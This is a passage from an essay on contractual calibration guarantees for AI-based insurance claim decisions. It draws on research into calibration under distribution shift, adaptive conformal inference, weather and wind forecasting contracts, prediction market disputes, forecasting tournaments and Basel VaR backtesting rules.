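Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. The median ECE was 0.102 without correction, 0.072 with temperature scaling fitted on undistorted photographs, and 0.032 for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling worsened the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

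Recent results for language models are mixed. *XDecideBench* (2026) fitted a single temperature on English data and applied it to other languages. For one Qwen model, this lowered ECE from 0.132–0.199 to 0.029–0.088. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that corrections can transfer well between subjects if the model errs in the same direction on both. If the model is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on the other, a correction fitted on the first will move confidences on the second the wrong way.

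That helps explain a less encouraging result for chest X-rays. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of X-rays, where the models were underconfident, and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones. ECE didn't improve consistently, so the hospital would have had no reliable gain to offset the higher confidence in wrong predictions.

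A model can also look well calibrated only because errors on different subjects cancel out. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) tested small decision models on about 300,000 questions. For the smallest model, temperature scaling reduced overall ECE from 1.07% to 0.28%, but ECE was 1.1% for medical questions, 1.7% for general ones, 3.1% for finance and 4.0% for law. The provider would meet a 1% ECE limit on the mixed test but exceed it for any customer that worked in just one of these fields.

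Calibration can improve on later data. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared forecasts for events settled by the end of 2024 with forecasts for events settled from mid-2025, after most of the models' training data ended. For Anthropic's Opus models, the calibration part of the Brier score improved from 0.023 to 0.012, but resolution, which measures how well forecasts tell events apart, fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The overall Brier score still improved from 0.207 to 0.193, partly because the later outcomes were less evenly split between yes and no.

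Customers that build their own confidence predictor face another kind of shift when the main model changes. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a predictor that estimates partway through a coding task whether an agent will succeed. Its calibration errors usually varied little across agents it had not been trained on. But it overstated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11, even after a base-rate correction. A second benchmark didn't confirm either error, so both may be specific to the first benchmark's tasks. Still, an average over all agents would have hidden them, so a customer should test its predictor on each new model.

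### Repairs and their prices

Recalibrating on recent cases works for all three kinds of shift if the new conditions last. The main drawbacks are the expense of labels and the delay. If the insurer waits for claims to settle, the correction will fit the claims of several months ago. A change in base rate is cheaper to correct because the formula needs only one new number. For $12,000, the insurer could label 400 claims and estimate a fraud rate of 20% to within about four percentage points. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when performance drifts rapidly, not only on a fixed annual or twice-yearly schedule.

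If only the mix of claims has changed, the parties can reuse old labels by reweighting them. When the flood share rises from 25% to 50%, each old flood claim counts double and each motor claim counts two-thirds. This gives the correct figure of 86% without new labels, but the estimate is noisier. A set of 400 labels, 100 of them for floods, becomes only as precise as about 300 unweighted labels. If the flood share rose to 90%, it would be only as precise as about 120. Reweighting can't help with a type of claim that was missing from the old data. Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that it also assumes the relation between input and outcome is unchanged.

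Their own method makes no such assumption. It adjusts conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, as outcomes arrive. If the parties want the set to miss the right answer 10% of the time, the method starts with a working miss rate α<sub>1</sub> of 10% and updates it after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the 10% target, err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the working rate adjusts. With γ at 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

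The long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. If the working rate falls below zero, the method lists every possible answer and can't miss, so the working rate can't keep falling. A similar limit stops it from rising indefinitely. With these settings, the number of misses never differs from the permitted number by more than 181.

The guarantee is useful over 10,000 cases, because it keeps the miss rate between 8.2% and 11.8%. Over 400 cases, it permits as many as 221 misses, or 55%. This is a worst case, and the method did much better when Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows, while a version that did not adapt failed badly on some of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

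The guarantee also does little to limit the miss rate in any one month or group. The insurer's miss rate could be 5% for nine months and 25% during a three-month storm season, and still average 10%. It would also average 10% if it were 4% on motor claims and 28% on flood claims, with three times as many motor claims. A provider could meet the long-run target by listing every possible answer for nine claims in ten and no answer for the tenth. The contract would still need the limit on set size and the separate group tests described earlier. The insurer also learns outcomes too late for the method to adjust after every claim.

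### Detecting a shift without labels

Anyone can see a change in mix as soon as the claims arrive, by counting the flood claims. Whether a change in base rate can be seen depends on what else has changed. Suppose a fraud model flags 60% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. At a fraud rate of 10%, it flags 1,050 of 10,000 claims. If it later flags 1,600 of 10,000, the fraud rate has risen to 20%, provided the model still flags the same shares of fraudulent and honest claims.

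But the model would also flag 1,600 claims if the fraud rate had stayed at 10% and honest claims had begun to look more suspicious, so that it flagged 1,000 of the 9,000 honest claims. The two explanations require opposite corrections, but the number of flags is the same under both. Labelling a small sample of the flagged claims can distinguish them, because 75% of flagged claims are fraudulent under the first explanation and 37.5% under the second. Fifty labels, costing $1,500, would usually be enough.

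No label-free test can detect the court ruling on flood exclusions if the same kinds of claims keep arriving. The claims and the model's confidences have the same distribution before and after the ruling, so any test based on them would raise an alarm no more often than it would without the ruling. Solozobov's monitoring of card transactions missed this kind of change for the same reason.

Falling confidence is not a dependable warning either. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with unrelated images, most methods still gave highly confident predictions. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) proposes detecting new types of question and then updating the model until its stated confidence matches its own assessment of its answers. This needs no labels, but the model's self-assessment could be wrong in the same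 way as its confidence. The updates would also change a model that the contract may require the provider to keep fixed.

### Who can foresee, cause or control a shift

Some shifts will go unnoticed until the labels arrive, so the contract has to specify who pays for errors made in the meantime. It is usually cheapest to assign each risk to the party that can do the most about it.

| Cause | Who can foresee it | Who can limit the damage |
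|---|---|---|
| The insurer changes its prompt, products or workflow | The insurer | The insurer, by testing the change first and giving notice |
| A storm changes the mix of claims | Both expect storms, but neither knows when | The provider, by calibrating each type of claim, and the insurer, by reviewing more |
| Fraud becomes more common | Possibly the provider, if it serves many insurers | The provider, once someone has measured the new rate |
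| A court changes what is payable | The insurer's lawyers | The insurer, by telling the provider, which can then update the model |

Customers can cause shifts without meaning to. The insurer might install a filter that pays simple claims before they reach the model. Suppose that, before the filter, the model marked 6,000 decisions 90%. The 3,000 decisions on simple claims were right 96% of the time and the other 3,000 were right 84% of the time, which averages to 90%. Once the filter removes the simple claims, decisions marked 90% are right only 84% of the time, although the model treats each claim as before. Letting staff discuss claims with the model over several messages might also change its stated confidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this effect and finds it mainly in open-ended questions.

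Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues add that using a model can lead hospital staff to measure its inputs more carefully, which is good in itself but can distort the predictions.

### Four ways to allocate the risk

**A frozen reference sample.** The provider could promise calibration only on a fixed set of, say, 2,000 closed claims. It controls nearly everything that affects the result, so it can make the promise cheaply, and the parties can repeat the test without buying new labels. But the insurer bears the whole risk of shift. The kidney models would have passed a test on their 2003 data every year while overestimating the risk to current patients. This warranty suits a customer that can recalibrate the model itself or mainly wants protection against changes the provider makes.

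A promise about live data, meaning each month's actual claims, gives the insurer what it wants but makes the provider responsible for events it can't control. For example, after the insurer installed its filter, the model would make 480 errors on the remaining 3,000 decisions instead of the permitted 300. At $200 for each extra error, the provider would owe $36,000 because of a change the insurer made. The contract should therefore require notice of such changes and a new baseline after each.

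The provider will also charge for the risk of outside events. Suppose the insurer has 6,000 decisions a month marked 90%, and in one month out of 20 a shift lowers their accuracy to 80%. The provider would owe $120,000 for that month, so it would have to add $6,000 to its monthly fee of $20,000 to break even. A provider with many insurers in one region would need to add more, because one storm could trigger all of its warranties at once.

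The provider could instead promise calibration on live claims within a stated operating range. The contract might cover motor and home claims below $50,000, submitted with a named version of the prompt, as long as flood claims make up 15% to 35% of the total. If a monthly test of the inputs showed that the claims fell outside this range, the promise would be suspended. This is a reasonable way to divide the risk if the provider has tested the model throughout the range and the insurer controls what it sends to the model.

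The exclusion could excuse the provider almost whenever it misses its promise. If the provider has to perform only when claims are "materially similar" to its test data, it can search for a difference after every bad month and will probably find one. A statistical test can be just as bad. If an alarm on any of 20 independent features of the claims suspends the promise, and each feature has a 5% false-alarm rate, the promise will be suspended in 64% of months in which nothing has changed. With 10,000 claims, a test can also detect a rise in the share of flood claims from 25% to 26.5%, which would lower accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

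The limits should therefore be few, and wide enough to allow harmless changes. The provider should have to invoke the exclusion before anyone sees that month's labels, and it should apply only to the affected claims, so that a surge in flood claims doesn't excuse overconfidence on motor claims. The contract can also require the provider to prove that the exclusion applies, as insurers usually must under insurance law. The provider should lose something, such as part of its fee, during a suspension, and the customer should be free to leave if the suspension lasts more than two months.

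An input test will not suspend the promise after a court ruling, because the inputs look the same as before. Unless the contract says otherwise, the provider would be liable for a change that the insurer's lawyers were better placed to foresee. The parties should list such legal changes separately in the contract and give the insurer a few days to report them.

**Shared risk with a duty to recalibrate.** The cost of a shift has two parts, one that recalibration would remove and one that it would not. When the model was right on 90% of the 6,000 decisions, errors cost the insurer $120,000 a month. If accuracy falls to 80% while its stated confidence stays at 90%, errors cost $240,000. If the model were recalibrated to 80%, the insurer would instead review all 6,000 claims for $180,000. Recalibration would therefore remove $60,000 of the $120,000 increase. The other $60,000 would remain because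 the model is less accurate on the new claims.

The provider can reasonably pay for losses caused by the false confidence, since it promised calibration and can correct the figures. The insurer would bear the remaining losses, unless it also bought a promise about accuracy or resolution. To prevent a long dispute about causes, the contract could require 400 quick reviews whenever either side suspects a shift, with the $12,000 cost split equally. It could also require the provider to supply corrected confidences within two weeks of the results. The provider's payments should stop a few days after the insurer learns of the problem, because the insurer can then protect itself by sending those claims to human reviewers.

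This arrangement gives both sides a reason to act quickly, but the provider could escape its payments by marking every claim at 80%. It therefore also needs the earlier requirement that the model's Brier score beat the score from predicting the month's average rate for every claim. The arrangement works badly if shifts are so frequent that each correction is out of date before the next sample arrives. In that case the insurer would do better to buy a promise that covers only a narrow operating range and review everything outside it.

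## Forecasting and prediction markets as a precedent

Weather services, electricity companies and traders already stake money or reputation on forecasts. They have had to settle many of the questions the insurer faces, such as what counts as the event, who records it and what standard the forecast has to beat.

### Rain forecasts and the rain gauge

A weather service can score a rain forecast because it has defined what counts as rain. In the United States, the National Weather Service's chance of precipitation is the chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a given point during a stated period. A gauge at an official station shows within hours whether that much fell. The forecaster can't influence the weather, and the reading adds almost nothing to the service's costs because the service already keeps the record for other purposes.

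By the time Brier published his score in 1950, the US Weather Bureau had been using it for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed most of the early criticism of the score to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with confidence. His paper includes a calibration table for 85 forecasts.

| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
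|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but the forecasts overstated the chance of rain in every band above the lowest. Brier advised adjusting the scale, as engineers now do when they recalibrate a model.

He also saw that a baseline can depend on hindsight. In his ten-forecast example, a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.21, but nobody could have known beforehand that 30% was the right figure. A forecaster relying on a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.22. The insurer's baseline also depends on hindsight, because it uses each month's actual accuracy. If both sides expected 85% of decisions to be right and only 80% were, stating 85% every time would have scored 0.1625, compared with 0.16 for stating 80%. Against that baseline, the graded model's improvement is 0.0175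 instead of 0.015. A baseline fixed in advance therefore rewards a provider for noticing that the month's claims are harder, while a hindsight baseline rewards it only for distinguishing the claims it is likely to get right from those it is not.

Commercial forecasters have reason to please their audience as well as to be accurate. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim checked the Weather Channel's forecasts for 42 US locations in 2004 and 2005. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% were not, and overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. He attributed this to viewers minding unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day.

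A Brier penalty would only weakly discourage this. Stating 20% when the true chance is 5% raises the expected score by 0.0225, which adds 45 cents to the expected penalty at the insurer's rate of $20 per unit. An AI provider could have the opposite habit. If the insurer complains only about wrong decisions it accepted, the provider has a reason to give sound decisions a confidence below 85%, and the insurer then pays $30 to review each one.

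### Contracts with wind and solar forecasters

Grid operators and energy traders buy forecasts of how much electricity wind and solar farms will produce. Zack (2021) attributes poor purchases to buyers specifying the wrong objective, running badly designed trials or choosing unsuitable metrics. He describes the guidance that an expert group wrote in response. Part of it, IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Forecast Solution Selection* (2021), calls performance pay the most effective way to make a forecaster keep improving.

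The choice of metric can change the forecast. For example, a wind farm might have a 60% chance of producing 100 megawatt-hours and a 40% chance of shutting down in a storm and producing nothing. If the contract penalises average absolute error, the forecaster does best by stating 100, which has an expected error of 40, compared with 48 for stating the average outcome of 60. If the contract penalises squared error, the best forecast is 60. A grid operator couldn't tell from either number that it should arrange backup for the storm, so it should also ask for the probability of a shutdown. IEA Wind advises against relying on a single standard metric, partly because an average error doesn't reflect the extra cost of very large misses.

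A fair baseline uses only what the forecaster could have known at the time. The usual baseline is persistence, which assumes that output will stay at its latest measured level. If the buyer calculates it afterwards from corrected measurements, the forecaster has to beat a baseline that uses better data. The contract also excludes from scoring periods when the grid operator ordered the farm to produce less, turbines were out of service or the measurements were faulty. If the buyer's staff adjust the forecast before using it, the score should be based on the version the forecaster delivered.

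| Term | Wind or solar forecasts | A version for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Several measures that reflect the buyer's costs | Accuracy above the 85% threshold, and improvement in Brier score |
| Baseline | Persistence, from data available at the time | Average accuracy in the latest settled months |
| Exclusions | Ordered cuts, turbines out of service, faulty measurements | Incomplete files, and claims that staff altered after submission |
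| Pay at stake | Usually 10–30% of the yearly contract sum | $24,000–$72,000 on a fee of $240,000 a year |

IEA Wind leaves the exact pay formula to the parties but recommends a sliding scale with a maximum and a minimum. The maximum protects the buyer's budget, the minimum covers the forecaster's basic costs, and the slope between them always gives the forecaster something to gain. The insurer could put 20% of the yearly fee at stake:

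$$\text{bonus} = \$48{,}000 \times \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s}{0.20}\right)\right)$$

Here *s* is the proportional improvement in Brier score over the baseline. With the month's average as the baseline, the graded model's score is 9.4% better, and its provider earns $22,500. An all-or-nothing bonus for a 20% improvement would pay the provider nothing. Because the minimum payment is zero, the providers of the flat and misleading models both earn nothing, although the misleading model costs the insurer $60,000 a month more. If the scale extended below zero to a maximum penalty of $48,000, the misleading model's provider would lose $22,500.

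IEA Wind also warns that incentives can backfire when a buyer blends forecasts from several suppliers. If one supplier improves its method, the blend's old weights no longer fit, and the combined forecast can get worse. An insurer that averaged two providers' confidences would need each provider to rerun any improved model on old claims so that the insurer could recalculate the weights.

Some electricity rules charge generators directly for inaccurate forecasts. According to DNV's *Wind forecasting penalty under the PPA*, South Africa required forecasts from renewable projects in earlier bidding rounds but added a penalty for inaccuracy only in the fifth. The Government of Western Australia's *Operational Forecasting Review Consultation Paper* (2025) proposes to address the lack of an incentive to forecast intermittent generation accurately.

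The Indian state of Karnataka published a full formula for charging power plants for scheduling errors in its 2015 regulations. The error for each 15-minute block is the gap between scheduled and actual output, divided by the plant's available capacity. The first 15 percentage points are a free tolerance. The plant pays 0.50 rupees per kilowatt-hour for the next ten points, 1.00 rupee for the ten after that and 1.50 rupees for the rest. A plant with 100 megawatts available that schedules 60 and delivers 30 has an error of 30%, so it pays 2,500 rupees for the block, about $30. Because the charge rises gradually from zero, a small measurement error never causes a large payment.

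Regulators can also get the test wrong. Ofgem's *Demand Forecasting and Proposed Incentives* criticises a plan to reward Britain's National Grid for overestimating and underestimating demand equally often. With 30 forecasts a month for a given time of day, an unbiased model would have a more than 4% chance of incurring the maximum penalty by erring in the same direction at least 70% of the time. If the plan tested each of ten times of day separately, and their errors were independent, at least one would trigger the penalty in about 35% of months. The test also ignores the size of errors, so a forecaster could pass while missing by a wide margin every time.

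Renewable forecasting has an emerging trade practice, which AI services lack. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* reports that a second edition of the guidance came out in 2022 and that work on an international standard has been under way since 2023. A court interpreting a vague accuracy clause could consult documents like these.

### Prices as forecasts

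A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain by buying at 60 cents, and her purchases push the price up. The price therefore combines the views of many traders, weighted by the money they are willing to risk.

A prediction market differs from a warranty because nobody promises that the price is right. If the price proves badly calibrated, the traders who bought at it have already borne the loss and have no claim against the exchange. The insurer wants its provider to cover such losses.

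Markets need enough traders to produce a useful price. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids the problem by having a sponsor trade with anyone at a price set by formula. In the logarithmic version, if the sponsor has sold *y* contracts on "yes" and *n* on "no", the price of the next "yes" contract is

$$p = \frac{e^{y/b}}{e^{y/b}+e^{n/b}}$$

where *b* controls how slowly the price moves. Suppose *b* is $100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes in an 80% chance buys until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes about 138.6 contracts, which cost $91.63 in total because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens she collects $138.63 and makes $47.00, and if it doesn't she loses $91.63. These amounts equal 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) and 100 × ln(0.2/0.5), so her profit is the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous price. Because that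 score is proper, she expects to gain most by stopping at the probability she believes.

A second trader who moves the price down to 70 cents gains $40.55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $13.35 if it does. The sponsor pays only for the total improvement from the first price to the last, so it can't lose more than $69.31 (100 × ln 2), however many people trade.

The insurer could pay two providers in turn this way. The first would move each decision's confidence from a starting value of 80%, and the second would see the new figure and could move it again. The second provider would earn nothing by repeating the first's figure. For the graded model's provider to earn its usual $20,000 a month, *b* would have to be about $43, and each wrong decision marked 90% would cost that provider $30.

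Market prices are hard to beat on public questions. *The copier line* analyses ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI and human forecasters, and finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. These scores measure overall accuracy, but prices that are accurate on average can still be miscalibrated at the extremes. In a 2025 analysis of Kalshi, a US exchange, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found that cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied.

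A small average gap between price and outcome can still mean large losses for buyers. If contracts priced at 5 cents win 2% of the time, the gap is three percentage points, but buyers lose 60% of their money on average. A customer that acts on very high or very low confidence levels should therefore test calibration in those ranges separately.

### Two disputed settlements

Prediction markets settle on written criteria, so large sums can depend on the meaning of one word. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, a market that runs on cryptocurrency, bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30. The terms, quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, made a "consensus of credible reporting" the test. On June 24 he went to a NATO summit in an outfit that several major news outlets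 called a suit.

Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote in proportion to the tokens they stake. Someone first proposes an outcome, which others can dispute. Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction* notes that some well-known commentators mistook a proposed "Yes" for the final result. The guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three rounds of voting. About 93% of the voting power supported "No Suit Yet" in the first round and 94% in the second, and 93% supported "No Suit" in the third. The market settled as "No" on July 8, after total trading of $242 million.

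The voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Angry traders replied that the press had reached the consensus the rules required, and accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. The terms named a type of source but didn't specify how many reports made a consensus, or what to do if journalists used "suit" more loosely than tailors do. A contract that depends on whether "competent reviewers" would approve a claim has the same gap.

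The other dispute was about an exclusion in a market's rules. On February 28, 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Many holders of "Yes" in Kalshi's market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" expected $1 a contract. Chepkova (2026), in *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*, explains that the rules barred a "Yes" settlement if the outcome involved a death, because US regulations restrict profiting from one. Kalshi decided the outcome itself. It paid the last traded price from before the news, refunded fees and covered traders' net losses. Polymarket settled its similar market as "Yes".

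Traders then filed a class action for $54 million in federal court in California. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* (2026) quotes their argument that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the exclusion had been in the terms from the start and on the market page.

In this case, both sides agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether an exclusion could remove the most obvious way of winning. An AI provider could create the same problem by promising calibration on flood claims while excluding "severe weather events" in a separate document. The insurer should test every exclusion against the cases it most wants the promise to cover.

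Kalshi's rule is useful in one way, because it specifies a payment for a case that can't settle normally. The insurer's contract needs a similar rule for claims that nobody can label, such as those with lost files. It could exclude them, provided a neutral reviewer confirms the reason and the contract limits the number of exclusions.

### Tournaments and exaggerated forecasts

Tournaments reward forecasters with rank and prizes. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence research programme from 2011 to 2015, used the Brier score to evaluate forecasts from thousands of volunteers. It paid participants a modest fixed amount and named the top 2% "superforecasters". Most of the reward was therefore reputation, and a small difference in score could decide whether someone near the cutoff received the title.

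Awarding a single prize for the best score can destroy forecasters' incentive to be honest. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance. If everyone states 70%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the tie-break. A forecaster who states 71% instead wins outright whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 70%. The others will respond by going higher, until several state 100%. A forecaster then has a better chance by stating 0%, which wins if the event doesn't happen. The contest is stable when seven forecasters state 100% and three state 0%, because each has a one-in-ten chance and nobody gains by switching. The average forecast is still 70%, but the individual forecasts are useless.

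The insurer would create a contest like this if it promised next year's contract to whichever of two providers scored better. The scale of the contest helps, since nobody can win on 10,000 claims with one lucky guess, but a provider that was behind in December would still have a reason to gamble. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018. Each event awards one point by lottery, and with *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins it with probability

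$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(S_i - \bar S_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where *S* is a proper score between 0 and 1. If two providers have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, their scores are 0.91 and 0.75, and the better one has a 58% chance of the point. Whoever collects the most points wins. Honest forecasts give each provider its best chance as long as the events are independent. Splitting the claims between the two providers in proportion to their scores would be simpler and would also weaken the temptation to gamble.

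The forecasting platform Metaculus divides its prizes among several winners. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes bot tournaments with a $50,000 pool every four months. Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their scores relative to the other entrants, not by the average, so that a bot can't win with a few lucky answers. In spring 2026, two bots that answered 51 and 137 of the 297 questions would have placed in the top five by average score but finished 41st and 21st. Ranking by sum also gives forecasters a reason to answer questions on which they expect to beat the others, but they can still skip those on which they expect to do badly.

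Rank also depends on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a simple bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but only 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A provider that advertises a top-3% ranking may be comparing its model mainly with people who answered only a few questions.

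### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus also compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The head-to-head score is logarithmic, and a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score for each season.

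| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of them individually still beat every bot. Other contests show similar progress. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie on the institute's own benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) found that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, with AI systems in five of the top ten places.

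Even a well-run tournament has too few questions for a precise comparison. The spring comparison used 99, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the true difference were −1.25, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would need about 1,800 questions, or about 18 seasons' worth. The insurer collects that many outcomes in a week, although it has to pay to have them labeled.

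The results also measure whole systems, not just the models inside them. According to Metaculus, the spring winner ran several searches for news, called more than one model and combined repeated runs. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which gave GPT-5.1 news and a standard prompt, did not reach the top ten. Combining more forecasts did not always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer tournament. A provider that quotes a tournament result should therefore have to supply the same searches, prompts and number of runs in the service it sells.

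### Public events and private claims

Anyone can check the evidence about a public event. Thousands of people examined photographs of Zelenskyy's jacket, and the losing traders could at least show them to others. The provider, however, can see the evidence on a claim only if it has negotiated access to the insurer's files. Unlike the insurer, Kalshi and the US weather service also had no bet on the outcomes they recorded.

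The disputes also differ in size. A single ruling settled $242 million of trading, which could justify several rounds of voting. A wrong claim decision costs the insurer $200, and even an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than that. The insurer needs a cheap procedure that gives consistent answers across hundreds of small disagreements, and it can tolerate occasional mistakes as long as they don't favour one side.

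The insurer couldn't simply open a market on its own claims, because outsiders would need to see private files to trade sensibly. The best-informed traders would be its own staff and the claimants, who can also influence whether a claim gets paid. Hanson's rule would solve the shortage of traders but not this conflict of interest.

Wind and solar contracts are a closer precedent, because a private buyer and seller score thousands of repeated forecasts. They can check those forecasts against an electricity meter. The insurer has no meter, but it could request confidence estimates for events its systems already record, such as whether a repair bill will exceed $5,000 or whether a claimant will appeal within 90 days. The provider could promise calibration on those events with little dispute over what happened. The repair bill is the better choice if an independent garage sets it, since the insurer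 can discourage appeals.

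## Bank regulation as a precedent

Bank supervision contains the clearest case of a calibration test with automatic financial consequences. A large bank forecasts every day how much its traders could lose, and its supervisor counts how often they lose more than the forecast. The count helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. Collecting the outcomes costs almost nothing, because the bank has to calculate its trading profit or loss every day anyway.

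### Exceptions, zones and multipliers

The forecast is value-at-risk (VaR), here the one-day loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank reports a VaR of $50 million and then loses $60 million, the supervisor counts an exception. A calibrated bank should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank's capital requirement for trading risk was roughly its ten-day VaR times a multiplier, which started at 3 and rose with the number of exceptions. The Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries put into their own law. Backtesting means comparing past forecasts with what then happened. The current standard, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones but starts the multiplier at 1.50.

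| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow (now "amber") | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The lower numbers apply to a different risk measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The proportional increases have hardly changed, so the lower numbers don't mean a lighter penalty. The test still counts losses beyond the 99% VaR.

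The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to correct for a VaR that covers less than 99% of days. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the reported VaR covers only 98%. If trading results follow a bell curve, a VaR that covers 99% of days is about 13% larger than one that covers 98%, so the multiplier rises by about that much, from 3 to 3.40. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve predicts, and the Committee accounted for this when it set the increases.

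Some smaller rules make the count harder to manipulate. A day on which the bank can't calculate its VaR or its result counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by leaving out a difficult day. Fees and commissions don't count as trading income, because they would offset losses. The bank also has to calculate both its actual result for each day and the result it would have had if its traders had kept the previous evening's positions. The supervisor uses whichever gives more exceptions.

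### Why there is a middle zone

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for every possible cutoff, assuming 250 independent days. The table shows three of these cutoffs.

| Model fails at | False alarms (true coverage 99%) | Missed at 98% coverage | Missed at 97% | Missed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
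| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | Below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A gap of one or two points in coverage matters because, on a bell curve, a VaR that covers 97% of days is 19% lower than one that covers 99%. The Committee rejected a single threshold because no cutoff catches most models with such a gap without also failing many accurate ones. It sorted results into three zones instead. Red results almost certainly come from a bad model, green ones give little cause for concern, and those in between could come from either a good or a bad model.

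In the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone should generally expect a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. The burden of proof is therefore on the bank. It has to document each exception, and the Committee sorts the possible explanations into four groups:

- **The system is wrong.** For example, an overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or a program divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. The increase should apply, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model.
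- **The model is imprecise.** It might leave out a relevant interest rate. The increase should apply if this bank's model has the problem more often than others.
- **The bank was unlucky, or markets behaved in a new way.** The supervisor can waive the increase, because nearly all models fail to predict a sudden bout of volatility.
- **Traders changed their positions during the day.** The model may be sound, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

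The current standard is firmer. It states that in the amber zone the supervisor will impose an increase, though under the guidance supervisors should still encourage the bank to present more information first.

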